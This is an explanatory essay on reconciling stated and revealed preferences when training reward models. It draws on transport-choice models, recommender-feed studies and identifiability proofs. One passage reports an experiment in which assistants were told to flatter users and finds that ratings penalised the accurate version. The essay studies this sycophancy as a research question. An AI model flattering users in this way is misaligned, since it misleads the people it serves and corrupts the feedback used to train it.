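| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Told to be mildly flattering | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Told to be strongly flattering | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

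People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. They did not rate the flattering versions higher than the one with no special instructions, which already agreed with users much of the time. Training on such ratings might therefore do little to reward extreme flattery, but it would penalise removing the ordinary kind. The final quality of the emails did not differ significantly between versions.

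This does not show that people prefer wrong answers. The policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, had no correct answer, and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in a separate test that the participants never saw. The instructions also changed both tone and content, so people may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed with them. If so, a warmer version could be just as accurate and more popular.

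### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than surveys, partly because of hypothetical bias. In a survey, people can describe who they would like to be. They give up nothing by ranking caring above power, and that ranking may be a poor guide to what they want to read after a long day at work. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study could also answer "yes" to every tweet, whereas people who are actually reading posts have less time for the next one after each one they read.

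On this view, some of the gaps above are not failures. Someone who cares about nature may reply to a post attacking environmental rules because they care. They reject the values in the post but express their own by replying, and they may be glad of the chance to argue. The people who rated the accurate assistant lower may likewise value truthfulness but not want to be contradicted about the four-day week. When they asked for truthfulness in a survey, they did not have to say how much friendliness they would give up for it.

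In the experiments in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people used controls to weight the values they wanted to see in their feeds. The resulting feeds matched their values and differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones. But Epstein told 404 Media that feeds which only match people's values could become echo chambers. He speculated that many people would also like to see a diverse set of views, which his 19 values might not capture.

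A further experiment, in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted to want. People were more likely to choose the items that matched their actual preferences, and they enjoyed them more, a benefit that a developer who looked only at people's ideals would miss. But they also felt that their time had been less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. If they acted on those answers, the platform would get more clicks at first but fewer subscriptions later.

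## Inferring one reward from stated and revealed preferences

Reward models fitted separately to survey answers and behaviour will often disagree. Transport researchers have a way of fitting a single reward to both, which Ben-Akiva and Morikawa set out in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990). Bhat and Castelar note that marketing and travel researchers have long used the two kinds of data together.

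Each kind of data has gaps that the other can fill. Faster trains usually cost more, so records of past journeys show little about how travellers trade time against money. A survey can vary the two separately, and it can include products that hardly anyone has bought yet. But only real choices show how many people act on what they say. *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles* (Brownstone, Bunch and Train, 1999) combined Californian households' real car choices with their hypothetical choices among petrol, electric, methanol and natural-gas vehicles.

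### The joint model

The method assumes that both kinds of choice depend on the same reward difference d between two options, A and B:

log-odds of really choosing A = d

log-odds of saying one would choose A = μ × (d + b)

The logistic function turns these log-odds into probabilities, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The shift b makes A more attractive in the survey than in reality, or less attractive if b is negative. The scale μ measures how consistent stated answers are compared with real choices, and is below 1 if the stated answers are noisier. If d = 1, b = 0 and μ = 0.5, people choose A 73% of the time in reality but say they would only 62% of the time.

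The reward difference is a weighted sum of features, such as price and travel time, and those weights are the same in both formulas. To fit the model, a researcher finds the weights, shift and scale that maximise the log-probability of all the choices together. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada (1991), in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, also describe a slightly less precise method that works with ordinary software:

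1. Fit the stated choices alone. This gives every weight multiplied by μ, because stated choices cannot separate the two.
2. Use those weights to score the options that people really faced, and fit the real choices with this score as a feature. Its coefficient is 1/μ.
3. Multiply the features in the stated data by μ, pool the two datasets and fit all the weights again.

Suppose step 1 gives a weight of 0.6 for accuracy and −0.3 for every extra hundred words. If the coefficient in step 2 is 2, then μ is 0.5 and the weights in real choices are 1.2 and −0.6. To predict what people will do, the researcher uses the first formula, which has no shift and a scale of 1. *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026), a travel study, has the same structure. Its survey included e-scooters and shared electric bikes, but it tests its predictions only on real trips.

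Morikawa and colleagues applied the method to a Japanese route where the rail operator wanted to know how many passengers better carriages would attract. Only four of the 26 daily trains had them, and those were always full, so the researchers could not measure demand from past journeys alone. They combined 255 real choices between train, bus and car with 434 hypothetical ones. The joint model predicted that 13 such trains a day would raise rail's share of trips from 73.5% to 77.4%.

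The joint model also reproduced the existing shares almost exactly, as it must, because the baseline appeal of each mode of transport comes from the real choices. The assumption of shared weights is less secure. The estimated value of an hour of a business traveller's time was about 1,500 yen from the real choices alone, 400 from the stated choices alone, and 560 from the joint model. The two separate models together fit better than the joint one by 7.2 units of log-probability, with three more parameters. If the weights were the same, chance would produce an improvement that large about once in 400 times. This test overstates the evidence, because each respondent gave several stated answers. Those respondents were all bus or car passengers, so the difference may also lie between groups of passengers rather than between stated and real choices. Still, the same problem could arise when pooling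 annotators' comparisons with users' choices. If users in a hurry care more about length than annotators do, length needs a separate weight in each source.

### A shift or a change of scale

Suppose 60% of people say they would take an option and 40% do take it. The log-odds are 0.41 in the survey and −0.41 in reality, so if μ is 1, the shift is 0.81. Now suppose 75% say they would take a second option, a log-odds of 1.10. Subtracting 0.81 leaves 0.29, so the model predicts that about 57% will take it. Multiplying 75% by the ratio 40/60 would give 50%, but that rule implies that no option could attract more than 67% of people.

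The 57% depends on the assumption that μ is 1, which the first option cannot test. It provides one equation for two unknowns, and these combinations all fit it perfectly:

| Scale μ | Shift b | First option: predicted to take it | Second option: predicted to take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 40% | 73% |
| 1 | 0.81 | 40% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 40% | 49% |

Observing how many people actually choose the second option would show which row is right, but this requires many people. If the true μ is 1 and each of the four percentages comes from a separate group of 100 people, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.6. With groups of 1,000, it is about 0.2. Options that differ more in popularity give a better estimate, and adding a third option would test whether any single shift and scale fit all three.

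For a comparison of two AI answers, where an equal shift cancels out, only the scale would need correcting.

### Calibrating a large survey with a small sample

Real choices are expensive to observe, so researchers sometimes record both stated and real choices for a small group and use the results to correct a large survey. Loomis describes a version called CVM-X, which Fox and colleagues proposed in 1998. After the survey, some respondents take part in a laboratory experiment with the same product, where the researcher records what they say they would pay and what they actually pay. If they say $12 and pay $8 on average, the researcher multiplies the survey's values by two-thirds.

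A developer could do something similar by collecting 10,000 hypothetical choices from annotators and a few hundred from users who have to live with the assistant they pick. The small sample would limit the precision. In the example above, suppose the 60% and the 40% came from separate groups of 200 people each. Even if μ is known to be 1 and the 75% is exact, the 95% interval for the second option runs from 47% to 67%, and another 10,000 hypothetical answers would not narrow it. Fox and colleagues warned that a correction measured on products they could hand over in a laboratory might not transfer to public goods. By the same reasoning, a correction measured on email drafts may be wrong for medical questions.

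*Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) treats stated answers as evidence of what kind of person is choosing, without assuming any fixed shift or scale. Someone who reports a 90% chance of taking a job at any wage differs from someone who reports 90% at a high wage and 10% at a low one, even if both exaggerate.

Their example is the effect of poor health on whether older Americans work. In 2016, a national survey asked people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good and if it was bad, and the 2018 survey recorded what happened. Simply comparing healthy and unhealthy people may mislead, because the two groups may also differ in traits such as their taste for leisure. The researchers therefore compare people who gave the same answers in 2016 but later differed in health, and average the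 result over all the patterns of answers.

Survey answers implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Actual choices implied a smaller effect, and combining the two kinds of data gave an estimate close to that smaller one. In this case, exaggeration in the survey mattered more than hidden differences between people, provided the answers captured those differences. The method gives a single estimate only when the same people supply both kinds of data. Otherwise it gives an upper and a lower limit.

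### Impulse and considered preference

Behaviour can be distorted too, although the methods so far treat the survey as the distorted source. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl.

They model someone scrolling through a feed. Each item triggers an impulse to see another with probability p, and then the person continues without thinking. Otherwise the person's considered preference decides. After each item there is a probability q that the person is still interested. An item is worth v while the interest lasts and nothing afterwards, and viewing it always costs W, the value of doing something else. On average,

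items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the time when the person is still interested, and the second covers the time when only impulse keeps them there. This table assumes v = 3 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
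| Triggers more impulses | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |

Both changes double the length of a session, so a platform that records only session length cannot tell them apart. If the platform keeps raising p, sessions lengthen until they reach 15 items, where the net value is zero. Beyond that, a person who can foresee how the visit will go stops coming, and engagement drops to zero.

A small amount of other data can separate the two cases. If people say they wanted to see five items and they saw ten, the extra five equal p/(1 − p), so p is 0.83. A platform can also check whether fewer people visit as sessions get longer, or suggest a break and see whether people leave at once. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys, which are far scarcer than records of behaviour, to decide how far to trust those records. They also point out that content that triggers impulses may be worth more to people too,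 so the lowest possible p is not always best.

The model is theoretical, and the survey it needs is open to bias. For example, people may understate how long they wanted to scroll because a smaller number sounds more respectable.

### Using one signal to interpret the rest

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) start with one action whose meaning seems clear, clicking "See less often" on a Twitter notification about a tweet. They assume that nobody does this for a tweet they value, and use the click, which they call an anchor, to work out what other actions mean.

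In a simplified example, suppose people value half of all notifications and click "See less often" on 2% of those they don't value. If they click it on 0.2% of the notifications they reply to, which is a tenth of that rate, then they didn't value 10% of those notifications and valued the other 90%. The platform can then rank items by the probability that the person values them, given everything the person did, instead of choosing a weight for each action by hand.

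This only works if people are equally willing to complain about an unwanted tweet whatever else they have done with it. They are not, because people often open a tweet before deciding they dislike it. Suppose they click "See less often" on 1.4% of the tweets they open. At the 2% complaint rate, 70% of opened tweets would seem unwanted. But if people complain about 4% of the unwanted tweets they have opened, the true share is 35%.

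The researchers found this problem when they fitted the method to three days of data covering millions of users. The table shows the estimated probability that a person valued a tweet, given one action.

| Action | Ignoring that opening leads to complaints | Allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watched the video | 25% | 77% |
| Clicked on a link | 32% | 84% |
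| Replied | 57% | 93% |

After one change to the assumptions, most actions counted as evidence for value instead of against it. The researchers preferred the second version partly because its results matched what they expected, so its plausible ordering of actions is not independent evidence that it is right. The 93% for replies is especially doubtful, since someone who replies in anger but enjoys the argument may never click "See less often". Milli, Belli and Hardt suggest checking such estimates against surveys of what people value, which would be a much stronger test.

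### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Each method adds an assumption about how people's answers or actions relate to what they want.

| Method | Data it needs | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model | Stated and real choices with features in common, from the same people or different ones | People make the same trade-offs in both |
| Calibration | A small group measured both ways and a large survey | The same correction applies to the rest of the survey |
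| Méango and colleagues | Stated probabilities and later choices, preferably from the same people | People with the same answers don't differ in other ways that affect both their circumstances and their choices |
| Impulse model | Session lengths, plus surveys, visit counts or design tests | The considered preference is the real one |
| Anchor | Records of behaviour that include one clear signal, from both random and selected recommendations | What the signal means, and which actions lead to it |

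More data can test some of these assumptions, but some assumption will always remain. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, including all the person's biases. Suppose someone always picks the more flattering of two answers. There are at least three explanations:

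- The person wants flattery and chooses well.
- The person hates flattery and always chooses the worse option.
- The person has no preference and picks flattering answers out of habit.

All three explanations predict the same choice every time, so watching the person for longer cannot distinguish them. The choices don't rule out the second explanation, absurd as it sounds. We reject it because we assume that people are at least roughly competent at getting what they want.

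Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this kind of ambiguity. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to that length, so a reward and its opposite are about equally simple. Another of the simplest explanations is that the person is perfectly competent and their reward is for doing exactly what they do. A realistic account is longer because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. One experiment, for instance, found that an irrelevant number affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine.

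Armstrong and Mindermann give informal arguments for the conjecture that realistic accounts need more information than the behaviour contains. The proof that behaviour fits any reward doesn't depend on this conjecture.

Answering a survey is also a behaviour, so the developer must still assume how the answers relate to the reward. In the 60% and 40% example, the joint model attributes the shift of 0.81 to the survey, so the reward it learns matches the 40%. A developer could instead attribute the shift to real-life choices, assuming that people want the option but never get round to taking it, and the reward would then match the 60%. Both versions fit the data equally well and predict that 40% will take the option.

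Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that a developer could try to write down. The Bradley-Terry model already includes one such assumption, that people choose the better option more often than the worse one.

### Which source should win

Forecasters have good reason to rely on actual choices. Morikawa and colleagues predict from the real-choice formula because a rail operator needs to know how many people will board, whether or not boarding is a wise choice. Economists have also traditionally favoured behaviour over stated preferences, though Méango and colleagues report that this is changing.

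An assistant that acts for someone has a different aim from a forecaster. If a user reads late into the night and regrets it, a system that predicts this perfectly and supplies more to read has not served the user well. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore assume that a person's considered preference is their actual one. A drawback is that their model counts everything a person views on impulse after losing interest as a loss, so it gives no value to the enjoyment someone gets from half an hour of idle scrolling.

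Another possibility is to show people where their stated preferences and their choices conflict, and let them correct a mistake in either. Suppose a user asked for frank criticism but chose the gentler version eight times out of ten. The assistant could point this out and ask whether to follow the request or the choices. The user might want gentle comments on early drafts and frank ones on the final version, a distinction that was in neither the request nor the choices.

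However, what people endorse can depend on how someone presents the conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which participants judged the rational choice in a pair of gambles, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for one answer. The order of questions can also change how people describe their values. An assistant that asks "Do you want me to stop flattering you?" may get a different verdict from one that asks "Do you want me to be harsher?" It would be safer to ask in more than one way and to treat an answer that changes with the wording as unsettled.

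AI models already resolve such conflicts without asking anyone. Ellis and Huang gave models a person's written prompt and their 13 earlier lottery choices, and looked at cases where the prompt alone and the choices alone led to different predictions. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the prompt in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang suggest that this reflects differences in how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models, but did not test that. Two people with identical instructions and histories could therefore get different decisions if they use different assistants.

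The choices were the more accurate guide, and must have been right in about 56% of the conflicts Claude faced. If Claude's preference for the prompt had been unrelated to which prediction was correct, Claude would have been right in only about 48% of them. But the experiment scored every prediction against what the person chose next, so it cannot show that choices should be trusted over stated preferences. If someone's prompt described how they would like to choose and they then chose differently, a prediction that followed the prompt counted as wrong. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when people choose differently from what they say they want because of impatience or a wish to look good, their true preference may be unclear.

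An assistant could ask each person about the three or so conflicts found in this experiment without annoying them much, but it would face far more in daily use. It could follow past choices when little is at stake, such as the length of a greeting, and ask when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. The developer would still have to decide which mistakes are serious, and the user's choices and statements may conflict on that too.
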